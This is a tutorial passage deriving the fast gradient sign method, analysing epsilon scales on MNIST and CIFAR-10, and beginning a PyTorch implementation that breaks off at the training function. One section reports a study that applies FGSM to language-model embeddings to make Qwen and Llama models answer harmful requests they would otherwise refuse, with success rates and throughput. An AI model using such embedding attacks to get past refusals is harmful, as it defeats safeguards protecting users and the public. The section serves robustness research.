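# The Fast Gradient Sign Method: derivation, a PyTorch implementation from raw gradients, and the effect of epsilon on MNIST and CIFAR-10

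## What problem does the fast gradient sign method solve?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a way to make a trained image classifier give a wrong answer by changing the image very slightly. It moves each pixel value up or down by at most a small amount, epsilon, and uses a single gradient computation to choose the direction for every pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (December 2014). A year earlier, a group that included two of them had shown that such images exist, but had needed a slow numerical optimiser to find them.

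The usual illustration of the method comes from the 2014 paper. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labels a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with an epsilon of 0.007, it labels the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a human viewer sees no change. The confidences matter as much as the label, because the network is far more confident in the wrong answer than it was in the right one. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiology, reprints the picture and gives these confidences in the caption.

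### Classifiers, loss and two kinds of gradient

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, $x$, and returns one of $k$ labels. A neural network does this through a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable constants, the weights $\theta$, come from training. Its last layer outputs $k$ numbers, one per label, which may be positive or negative. These are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_k$. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

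$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the label with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability. If three labels have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts the first label.

Training requires a measure of how bad a prediction is. For classifiers, this is usually the cross-entropy loss, $J(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label $y$. In the example above, the loss is about 0.41 if the first label is correct and about 2.41 if the third is. The loss approaches zero as $p_y$ approaches one and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero.

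Loss and error are related but different quantities, and a correct prediction can have a higher loss than a wrong one. Suppose a network with ten labels gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 and every other label less. Its prediction is correct, with a loss of 1.20. If it instead gives the correct label 0.45 and another label 0.55, its prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. FGSM increases the loss, and it causes an error only if that increase makes a wrong label the most probable.

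The loss depends on both the weights and the image, so it has a gradient with respect to each. The weight gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved slightly while the image stayed the same. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly subtracting a small multiple of this gradient from the weights. The input gradient, $\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$, gives the same information for each pixel value, with the weights held fixed. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for applying the chain rule backwards from the loss, can compute either gradient. The two differ greatly in their number of entries. In *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, Inkawhich (2018) attacks a small digit classifier whose layer sizes imply about 1.2 million weights. Its weight gradient has one entry for each weight, while its input gradient has only 784, one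 for each pixel.

Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the two uses side by side. Training solves $\min_\theta J(\theta, x, y)$. An attack takes $\theta$ as given and solves

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} J(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\Delta$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make.

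### Adversarial examples, the max norm and the attacker

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies them. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) quotes a broader definition from Goodfellow, which covers any input that an attacker designs to make a model err, however large the change. For images, researchers normally require the change to be small, since otherwise replacing a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon would count as a successful attack.

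FGSM measures the size of a change by the max norm, the largest absolute entry of a vector:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The attacker must keep $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means that no single pixel value may change by more than epsilon, though all of them may change by that much at once. This constraint is quite different from a limit on Euclidean distance. If all 784 pixel values change by 0.1, the max norm of the change is 0.1 and its Euclidean length is 2.8. If one pixel changes from 0 to 1 and the rest stay the same, both are 1. A small epsilon therefore allows a faint change across the whole image but not a single conspicuous dot.

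The max norm is a convenient but rough proxy for what people notice. Mądry and colleagues point out that it doesn't capture small rotations and shifts. A slightly rotated photograph looks the same to a viewer, but many of its pixel values may have changed a lot.

Inkawhich distinguishes a white-box attacker, who has access to the model's architecture and weights, from a black-box attacker, who sees only its inputs and outputs. The basic form of FGSM is a white-box attack because backpropagating to the pixels requires the weights. It is also untargeted, which means it succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Full access to the weights is a strong assumption for an outside attacker, but developers testing their own models have it.

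### From a costly optimiser to one gradient

The 2013 work posed the problem differently. Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label $l$ and looked for the shortest change $r$, in Euclidean length, that would make the classifier output $l$ while every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. In general that problem is hard to solve exactly. They replaced it with an easier one:

$$\text{minimise } c\,\|r\|_2 + J(\theta, x + r, l) \quad \text{subject to } x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

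The loss in this expression is computed for the wrong label $l$, so lowering it moves the image towards $l$, while the constant $c$ sets how heavily distance from the original is penalised. The solver was box-constrained L-BFGS, an iterative method that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. The "box" is the permitted pixel range. Nobody knows the right $c$ in advance, so a line search tries several values, with a fresh optimisation for each, to find what *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes as the adversarial example of minimum distance. A single image therefore requires several optimisations, each of which takes many gradient computations.

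The procedure was slow, but Szegedy and colleagues used it to find adversarial examples for every network and every sample they tried. One of their networks for handwritten digits had two hidden layers of 100 units. An average distortion of 0.058 per pixel (a root mean square, with pixels running from 0 to 1) was enough to reduce its accuracy on the training images to 0%. Considerably larger random Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors in the same network. The size of a change therefore explains little of its effect, and an attacker has to find the right direction.

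Training on adversarial examples can make a network resistant to them, but new examples must be generated as the weights change. On a training set of 60,000 digits, one new example per image means 60,000 attacks for each pass through the data. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as impractical when each attack requires a slow constrained optimisation. They offered the fast gradient sign method as a way to generate the examples with less computation.

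Their method also turns the earlier question round. Instead of fixing the wrong label and looking for the smallest change, it fixes the size of the change and tries to raise the loss on the correct label as far as that size allows. The answer is one line:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))\big)$$

The sign function returns +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative entry and 0 for zero. The term with epsilon comes from the 2014 paper. Inkawhich adds the clipping, which sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1 so that the result is still a valid image.

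Suppose three pixels have values 0.50, 0.02 and 0.98, the input gradient at those pixels is +0.003, −0.2 and +1.4, and epsilon is 0.1. The step gives 0.60, −0.08 and 1.08, and clipping turns these into 0.60, 0 and 1. The first pixel moves by the full 0.1 even though its gradient is the smallest in magnitude. The other two move by only 0.02 because they were already close to the ends of the range.

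FGSM takes one forward pass and one backward pass to perturb an image, then a second forward pass to check whether the predicted label has changed. The method doesn't guarantee that it will. Using the sign of the gradient is the best choice if the loss is linear over a distance of epsilon, but this is only approximately true for real networks, and attacks that take several smaller steps usually cause more misclassifications.

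### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the scale of epsilon

MNIST and CIFAR-10, two small image datasets, are the usual test beds. MNIST contains handwritten digits from 0 to 9, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is greyscale and has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. *The MNIST Database* reports that half of the test digits come from a set that NIST, the American standards institute, collected among Census Bureau employees, and half from a set it collected among high-school students. The first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so attacking only the first thousand to save time is likely to overstate the model's accuracy under attack.

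CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has red, green and blue values, so an image has 3,072 values, about four times as many as an MNIST digit. The test set has exactly 1,000 images of each class, so a classifier that always predicted the same class would be 10% accurate.

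MNIST and CIFAR-10 both store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Most code divides these by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, and epsilon normally refers to that scale. One stored step is then 1/255, or about 0.004. An epsilon of 8/255 is about 0.031, and an epsilon of 0.25 allows a change of almost 64 steps. A change that large would heavily alter a photograph, such as a CIFAR-10 image, but Goodfellow and colleagues defend it for MNIST because the digits are essentially binary, with each pixel recording ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered images without difficulty.

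Normalisation introduces another scale, which causes a lot of confusion. For many networks, the code normalises each input by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. In Inkawhich's tutorial the standard deviation is 0.3081, so a change of 0.1 on the pixel scale becomes a change of about 0.32 in the network's input.

The panda's 0.007 is also in network units. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that it matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the image to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would be about 0.004. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* notes that the modification applies to the 32-bit numbers entering the network and leaves the 8-bit version of the picture unchanged, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* adds that an ordinary 8-bit PNG file could not store it. The panda is therefore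 good evidence about the function GoogLeNet computes, but weaker evidence about what someone could achieve by uploading an altered file.

### Counting the errors

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test images that it still labels correctly after the perturbation. Attack success rate is the share of images classified correctly before the attack that the classifier mislabels after it.

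Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right, and FGSM then turns 54 of those 90 into errors. Clean accuracy is 90%. The classifier still gets 36 images right, so accuracy under attack is 36%. The attack success rate is 54 out of 90, or 60%. The error rate on the attacked set is higher, at 64%, because it also counts the ten images the classifier got wrong before the attack. In general, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36).

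The distinction matters most for weak classifiers. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of only 50%, an attack with the same 60% success rate would reduce its accuracy to 20%. A reader who saw only the 20% and the 36% might conclude that the attack had worked better against this classifier. Inkawhich's code reports accuracy under attack. It skips any digit that the network misclassifies before the attack, counts the digits still classified correctly after the perturbation, and divides that count by all 10,000.

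## Why does linearising the loss give the sign of the gradient?

The attacker wants the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most while moving no pixel value by more than epsilon. This change is hard to find for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues describe the problem as highly non-convex, with possibly many local maxima, so a search can stop at one that isn't the highest. FGSM avoids the search by replacing the loss with a linear function that matches it near the clean image, because the maximum of a linear function within the epsilon limit is easy to find exactly.

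### From the loss to a sum over pixels

Let $g$ be the input gradient at the clean image, with one entry $g_i$ for each of the $n$ pixel values. The first-order Taylor approximation of the loss is

$$J(x + \delta) \approx J(x) + g \cdot \delta = J(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \delta_i.$$

This is the linearised loss. If $g_i$ is 0.5, raising pixel $i$ by 0.1 adds 0.05 to this loss, however the other pixels change. The term $J(x)$ is fixed, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum, subject to $-\epsilon \le \delta_i \le \epsilon$ for every pixel.

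Nothing in the sum or in the constraints connects one pixel to another, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. If $g_i$ is positive, $g_i \delta_i$ is largest at $\delta_i = +\epsilon$. If $g_i$ is negative, it is largest at $\delta_i = -\epsilon$. In both cases the term equals $\epsilon |g_i|$. If $g_i$ is zero, every choice gives zero, and the sign function leaves the pixel alone. The solution and its predicted gain are therefore

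$$\delta_i = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g_i), \qquad g \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |g_i| = \epsilon \|g\|_1,$$

where $\|g\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute entries.

The size of $g_i$ determines how much a pixel contributes to the gain, but not how far the pixel should move. The epsilon limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel by less doesn't allow another to change by more. Even a pixel with a tiny gradient should therefore change by the full epsilon.

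Chan (2020), in *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, reaches the same answer through Hölder's inequality, which limits $g \cdot \delta$ to at most $\|g\|_1 \|\delta\|_\infty$. A permitted change can therefore increase the linearised loss by at most $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, and the sign step achieves this maximum. The result also appears in work on training algorithms, where *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) shows that an optimiser which keeps only the signs of the gradient performs steepest descent with step length measured in the max norm.

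*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that the loss after a sign step differs from the true maximum by a term of order $\epsilon^2$. Halving a small epsilon halves the predicted gain but cuts the bound on the error to about a quarter. The proof uses a Taylor expansion, so it requires a smooth loss. It doesn't determine whether 0.1 or 8/255 counts as small for a particular network.

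### Why clipping costs nothing

The derivation so far ignores the pixel range. Suppose the attacker must also keep $0 \le x_i + \delta_i \le 1$. Each pixel then has a shorter interval to move in:

$$\max(-\epsilon, -x_i) \;\le\; \delta_i \;\le\; \min(\epsilon, 1 - x_i).$$

The term $g_i \delta_i$ is still linear, so the best choice is still one end of the interval. For a positive gradient, the new pixel value is $\min(x_i + \epsilon, 1)$. For a negative one, it is $\max(x_i - \epsilon, 0)$. Taking the full sign step and then clipping to $[0,1]$ gives the same values, so it solves the linear problem exactly with the pixel range included, as Chan also concludes.

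Clipping reduces the predicted gain to the sum of $|g_i|$ times the distance each pixel actually moves. In the three-pixel example of the previous section, the unclipped step has a predicted gain of $0.1 \times (0.003 + 0.2 + 1.4) = 0.160$. Clipping shortens the last two moves to 0.02, and the predicted gain falls to 0.032. This matters on MNIST, where pure black background pixels have the value 0 and can only become brighter. If the gradient at such a pixel is negative, clipping cancels its whole step.

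### Other ways to measure the change

The sign comes from the max norm. A different limit on the size of the change leads to a different step, as Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, set out for the three usual norms:

| Limit on the change | Best step for the linearised loss | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| Max norm at most $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g)$ | $\epsilon \|g\|_1$ |
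| Euclidean (L2) length at most $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon \, g / \|g\|_2$ | $\epsilon \|g\|_2$ |
| L1 norm at most $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ on the pixel with the largest $\lvert g_i\rvert$, in the direction of its sign | $\epsilon \|g\|_\infty$ |

With a Euclidean limit, all pixels draw on a common budget, so the attacker spends more of it where the gradient is larger. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) obtains these steps from one formula. For a limit in the $L_p$ norm, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$, the best step is

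$$\delta_i = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g_i) \left( \frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q} \right)^{1/(p-1)}.$$

At $p = 2$ the exponent is 1, so the step is proportional to the gradient. As $p$ approaches infinity, the exponent approaches zero and the bracket approaches 1 for every non-zero entry, leaving only the sign.

The same epsilon limits perturbations very differently under different norms. A full sign step on $n$ pixels has a Euclidean length of $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, and *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) uses this factor to compare budgets across norms. On CIFAR-10, a sign step with an epsilon of 8/255 has a length of about 1.74. Croce and Hein give 0.5 as the standard Euclidean budget, so the usual Euclidean attacker is much more restricted than the usual max-norm one.

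Clipping also stops being optimal when pixels share a budget. Take two pixels with gradients 3 and 4, values 0.4 and 0.9, and a Euclidean budget of 0.5. The unclipped step is (0.3, 0.4). Clipping cuts the second pixel's move to 0.1, which gives a gain of 1.3 and leaves part of the budget unused. Using the rest to move the first pixel by 0.49 instead of 0.3 would raise the gain to 1.87.

Multi-step attacks have a similar difficulty when they project an image back into the allowed region. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that applying the norm limit and then the pixel range gives the correct projection for the max norm, but in general not for the Euclidean norm. For the L1 norm, Croce and Hein found that attacks which applied the pixel range only after the norm limit were too weak, and that earlier work had therefore overestimated how robust its models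 were.

### Choosing the wrong label

An attacker who wants a particular wrong label $t$ should lower the loss computed for that label. The linearised problem is the same, except that the attacker now minimises the sum, so every sign flips:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t))\big)$$

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* presents FGSM in this targeted form, without the clipping. The targeted version differs from the untargeted one in its minus sign and in the label used in the loss. Code that changes only one of these moves the image in the wrong direction.

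With two labels, the targeted and untargeted steps are the same, because making one label less probable makes the other more probable. With three or more labels, they can differ, because the untargeted step follows a mixture of the directions towards all the wrong labels.

### A logistic example in full

Logistic regression, a classifier with two labels and no hidden layers, is simple enough to check by hand. It computes a score $s = w \cdot x + b$ and predicts +1 if the score is positive and -1 if it is negative. Its loss is $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$, where $y$ is the correct label. Let $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $b = 0$, $x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.4)$, $y = +1$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$.

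The clean score is $1.2 - 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1$, so the prediction is correct, and the loss is 0.287. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

$$g = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{1.1}}\, w = -0.250\, w = (-0.499, \; 0.250, \; -0.125).$$

The gradient's signs are (−, +, −). The step moves the image to $(0.2, 0.7, 0)$, which lies within the pixel range, so clipping changes nothing. The new score is $0.4 - 0.7 + 0 = -0.3$. The classifier now predicts the wrong label, and the loss is 0.854.

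The absolute values of the entries of $g$ sum to 0.874, so the linearised loss rises by $0.4 \times 0.874 = 0.350$ to 0.637. This is well below the actual loss of 0.854, but no other permitted change could have increased the loss more.

The score is exactly linear in the pixels, so the most it can fall is $\epsilon\|w\|_1 = 0.4 \times 3.5 = 1.4$, and the sign step achieves that. With the label +1, the loss always rises as the score falls, so the sign step also gives the highest reachable loss. The prediction was too low because the loss is a convex function of the score, so its curve lies above its tangents. The loss rises by 0.25 per unit fall in the score at a score of 1.1, and by 0.57 per unit at −0.3. The tangent doesn't include this increase in slope, but the increase doesn't affect which direction is best.

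By the same reasoning, the image's breaking epsilon, the smallest that brings the score to zero, is $1.1/3.5$, or about 0.314. Goodfellow and colleagues also use the attack's exactness to write the worst-case loss directly. For the label +1 it is $\log(1 + e^{\epsilon\|w\|_1 - w \cdot x - b})$, which gives 0.854 here without constructing the perturbed image. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% under FGSM with an epsilon of 0.25. Since FGSM is exact for this model, no other max-norm attack with the same epsilon could have produced a higher loss on any of those digits.

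### When a linear score isn't enough

*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) extends the result to any convex loss that never rises as the score moves further towards the correct label. The gradient must also be nonzero. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - ys)$, is one such loss, but in the example above it is zero at the clean image because the score of 1.1 exceeds 1. Its gradient there is also zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged, although the sign step from the logistic loss would have raised the hinge loss to 1.3. The logistic loss avoids this problem in exact arithmetic because its slope is never zero.

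FGSM can also be inexact when there are more than two labels, even if every logit is linear. Consider an image with a single pixel $x = 0.5$ and three labels with logits $0$, $2x - 2$ and $-6x$, where the correct label has the logit 0. The clean loss is 0.349. Its gradient is positive because the second label has the larger of the two wrong logits, and that logit rises as the pixel gets brighter. With an epsilon of 0.5, FGSM therefore moves the pixel to 1, where the loss is 0.694. Moving it to 0 would have raised the loss to 0.759, because the third label's logit rises faster in that direction. A targeted step towards the third label moves the pixel to 0. An attacker who runs a targeted step for each wrong label and keeps the result with the highest loss can therefore reach a higher loss than the untargeted step does.

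A deep network adds another source of error because its logits are not linear in the pixels. A later section examines empirically how much this matters.

### How small changes add up

The predicted gain is a sum over pixels, so it can be large even when every term is small. Goodfellow and colleagues make the point with a linear score. If $n$ weights have a mean absolute size of $m$, the sign step moves the score by

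$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon m n.$$

Suppose $m$ is 0.01 and epsilon is 0.1. The score moves by 0.78 with the 784 inputs of an MNIST image and by 3.07 with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, although no pixel changes by more than 0.1 in either case.

Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by epsilon, the contributions mostly cancel. Their total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\epsilon \|w\|_2$. For weights of equal size $m$, the standard deviation is $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, so the sign step has $\sqrt{n}$ times the typical effect of the noise. The ratio is 28 for 784 inputs and about 55 for 3,072. To match a sign step of 0.1 on an MNIST digit, typical random noise would need an epsilon of 2.8, nearly three times the pixel range. Unequal weights reduce the ratio somewhat. If they follow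 a bell curve centred on zero, it is about $0.8\sqrt{n}$, or 22 and 44 for the same input sizes.

This explains why networks that tolerate a lot of random noise, such as the digit classifier of Szegedy and colleagues, can fail under a much smaller change that is chosen deliberately. It also suggests that training on noisy images should offer little protection. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, on digits with random $\pm\epsilon$ noise. It misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

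In the formula $\epsilon m n$, $m$ depends on the number of inputs $n$. Standard practice gives a unit's initial weights a variance of about $1/n$, to keep its output at a stable scale, so their typical size shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the effect of the sign step then grows as $\sqrt{n}$. Going from 784 to 3,072 inputs roughly doubles this effect instead of quadrupling it, while the typical effect of random noise stays the same.

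They prove the $\sqrt{n}$ rule for a wide class of deep networks, but only before training. In their experiments, the link between image size and vulnerability persisted after both standard and adversarial training, but weakened under strong regularisation, which penalises large gradients.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) varied image size directly, training 192 networks on three image collections, each at four resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. Attacks needed less mean squared distortion at higher resolutions. Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than causing any wrong label, and the difference shrank as resolution rose. The attacks took many steps and used a Euclidean measure of size, so the results support the general idea that small changes add up,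 but not the FGSM formula itself.

The cause remains disputed. Some theorists argue that adversarial examples follow from the geometry of high-dimensional space, whatever the classifier, provided that each class of images is spread widely enough. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that the share of the space occupied by real classes shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows, in which case one of the main theorems makes no useful prediction. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues blame the classifiers rather than the images. The 2026 experiment doesn't settle the dispute because it varied the sizes of the networks and images together.

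### What a wrong gradient costs

An attacker may have only an estimate of the gradient. Suppose the estimated signs are right for pixels that hold a share $q$ of the total $\sum |g_i|$, and wrong for the rest. The pixels with correct signs add $\epsilon q \|g\|_1$ to the linearised loss and the others subtract $\epsilon (1 - q)\|g\|_1$, so the predicted gain is

$$(2q - 1)\,\epsilon\,\|g\|_1.$$

With $q = 0.75$, half of the full gain remains. At $q = 0.5$ the gain is zero, and below that the step lowers the linearised loss.

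The share depends on the size of the gradient entries, not on the number of correct signs. In the logistic example, getting only the third sign wrong still lowers the score from 1.1 to 0.1, because that pixel accounts for just a seventh of the total. Getting only the first sign wrong also leaves two of the three signs right, but it raises the score to 1.3.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested this tolerance for wrong signs on a network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They gave a randomly chosen 20% of the pixels the correct sign and the rest a random sign. About half of the random signs are right by chance, so $q$ is about 0.6 and the predicted gain is a fifth of the full value. With an epsilon of 0.05, the network still misclassified more than 60% of 1,000 images. The linear approximation predicts the same gain from an exact attack with an epsilon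 of 0.01, so the result reflects how large 0.05 is for ImageNet as much as it reflects tolerance. The error rate also includes any images that the network would have misclassified without the attack.

Knowing the signs of the largest gradient entries helps more. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) extended the experiment to MNIST and CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, correct signs for the 30% of pixels with the largest gradients were enough for a misclassification rate of about 70%. If gradient entries followed a bell curve, those pixels would account for about 58% of the total magnitude, so the attack would keep about 58% of its predicted gain.

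Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly used this tolerance to build an attack that needs only the value of the loss, not its gradient. It starts from a random guess at all the signs, flips every one of them, and keeps the flip if the loss rises. It then repeats this for each half of the pixels, each quarter, and so on. This works because the linearised loss is a sum with one term per pixel, so a block's best signs don't depend on the signs outside it. A complete search over 784 pixels would take about 2,000 evaluations of the loss, but the attack needed 12 on average to make a standard MNIST model misclassify an image.

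### Predicting the gradient from a forward pass

The attack can still work when some signs are wrong, so it can also skip the backward pass. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) estimates the input gradient from a hidden state, the list of numbers a network has computed partway through its forward pass. The method first runs ordinary forward and backward passes on training inputs and records each hidden state $h$ with its true gradient. It then uses linear regression to fit a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ so that $Ah + b$ approximates the direction of the gradient. For a new input, the attack runs the network only as far as the chosen layer, computes $Ah + b$, and takes a step along its signs.

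Logistic regression shows why such a prediction is plausible. Its gradient is always a multiple of $w$, so the signs are the same for every image with the same label. In a deep network the gradient changes from input to input, but the hidden state carries some information about how it changes. Ciosek and colleagues prove that, in an idealised model of very wide networks, the best prediction of the gradient from the hidden state has exactly the form $Ah + b$, though real networks meet the model's assumptions only roughly.

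They tested the method on language models and not on image classifiers. The attack altered the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of the text, to make a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. On requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, FGSM gave these results:

| Model | Success rate, exact gradient | Success rate, predicted gradient | Successes per second, exact | Successes per second, predicted |
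|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 6.8% | 0.65 | 4.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 11.6% | about 1.5 (rate × speed) | 8.49 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 15.4% | 1.37 | 7.28 |

Ciosek and colleagues report a 532% gain in throughput in their abstract, which is the increase from 0.65 to 4.11 successes per second. The gain comes entirely from speed. On Qwen3-4B the attack perturbed 60.5 inputs per second instead of 5.1, while the share of successful attempts fell by almost half. The method therefore suits someone who needs many adversarial examples and doesn't mind which inputs they come from. It is a poor way to measure how often a model fails, because it misses failures that the exact gradient would find.

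For the Euclidean version of the attack on Qwen2.5-3B, 59% to 65% of the predicted signs were correct. If the errors fell evenly on large and small gradient entries, the attack would keep 19% to 29% of the full gain by the $(2q - 1)$ rule. The true share is probably higher, since sign errors are more likely on entries close to zero. The cosine similarity between the predicted and true gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.33 and 0.43. If the entries followed a joint bell curve centred on zero, the share of the gain kept would equal this similarity, or 33% to 43%.

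Some of the results don't fit the linear calculation. On a second collection, JailbreakBench, the Euclidean attack on Qwen2.5-3B succeeded on 22% of requests with predicted gradients but only 8% with exact ones. The linear calculation can't explain this advantage, because no step of a given size can do better on the linearised objective than the exact-gradient step. The test had only 50 requests, and success depended on a judgement of the model's reply, which is only loosely related to the attack's objective. On the same requests, FGSM did worse with predicted gradients, succeeding on 4% compared with 22% with exact ones. On the other two models, FGSM with predicted gradients never succeeded on JailbreakBench, so its speed was of no use there.

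Fitting the regression also takes time. In the timed tests on Qwen2.5-3B, it took between 159 and 260 seconds, and the attacker had to perturb between 1,280 and 2,113 inputs to save that much time. A new model, or a change in the kind of input, may require a new fit. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets each contain more than 2,113 images, but these figures come from language models with billions of weights, where a backward pass is slow. A backward pass through a small digit classifier takes very little time, so there is much less time to save.

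## How is the method written in PyTorch with raw gradients?

PyTorch can compute the gradient of a loss with respect to an image as easily as with respect to the weights, so FGSM needs no attack library. The script below uses only torch and torchvision, which supplies datasets and image models. It trains one classifier for MNIST and another for CIFAR-10, attacks both, and prints their accuracy under attack at several values of epsilon. Four of the code blocks, in order, make up the complete file: the data and models, the training function, the attack, and the sweep over epsilon. The other blocks are examples or optional additions. The script relies only on functions much older than version 2.14, which PyTorch (2026) announced on 2 September.

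### Data and models on the pixel scale

```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F
from torch import nn
from torch.utils.data import DataLoader
from torchvision import datasets
from torchvision.models import resnet18
from torchvision.transforms import v2

device = "cuda" if torch.cuda.is_available() else "cpu"

# Whole numbers from 0 to 255 become floats from 0 to 1.
# There is no Normalize step here: the model does that itself.
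to_pixels = v2.Compose([v2.ToImage(), v2.ToDtype(torch.float32, scale=True)])

def make_loaders(name):
    dataset = {"mnist": datasets.MNIST, "cifar10": datasets.CIFAR10}[name]
    train = dataset("data", train=True, download=True, transform=to_pixels)
    test = dataset("data", train=False, download=True, transform=to_pixels)
    return (DataLoader(train, batch_size=128, shuffle=True),
            DataLoader(test, batch_size=250))

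class Normalised(nn.Module):
    """Accepts pixels from 0 to 1 and normalises them for the network."""
    def __init__(self, network, mean, std):
        super().__init__()
        self.network = network
        # Buffers move to the GPU with the model, but training ignores them.
        self.register_buffer("mean", torch.tensor(mean).view(1, -1, 1, 1))
        self.register_buffer("std", torch.tensor(std).view(1, -1, 1, 1))

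    def forward(self, x):
        return self.network((x - self.mean) / self.std)

def mnist_network():
    return nn.Sequential(
        nn.Conv2d(1, 16, 5, stride=2, padding=2), nn.ReLU(),   # 28 -> 14
        nn.Conv2d(16, 32, 5, stride=2, padding=2), nn.ReLU(),  # 14 -> 7
        nn.Flatten(),
        nn.Linear(32 * 7 * 7, 100), nn.ReLU(),
        nn.Linear(100, 10),                                    # ten logits
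    )

def cifar_network():
    network = resnet18(weights=None, num_classes=10)
    # Keep the full 32 by 32 resolution in the first layers.
    network.conv1 = nn.Conv2d(3, 64, 3, stride=1, padding=1, bias=False)
    network.maxpool = nn.Identity()
    return network
```

PyTorch stores a batch of images as a tensor, a multi-dimensional array of numbers. A test batch of 250 CIFAR-10 images has the shape 250 × 3 × 32 × 32 (images, colour channels, rows and columns). Many older scripts convert images with `ToTensor`. PyTorch's *ToTensor* documentation marks the `v2` version as deprecated and recommends the pair of transforms used here, which gives the same output up to floating-point precision.

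The `Normalised` wrapper takes unnormalised pixel values and normalises them before passing them to the network. An epsilon of 0.1 is therefore a tenth of the pixel range, and the valid range is always 0 to 1. Because the division by the standard deviation happens inside the model, the chain rule includes it in the gradient with respect to the pixels.

The MNIST network has 171,158 weights in two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by two fully connected layers. The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-18, whose residual blocks each add their input to their output. Torchvision's version suits larger photographs, and its first convolution and pooling layer would shrink a CIFAR-10 image to 8 by 8 before the first residual block. So the code replaces that convolution and removes the pooling layer. The resulting network has about 11.2 million weights.

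### Training and freezing the weights

```python
def train(model, loader, epochs):
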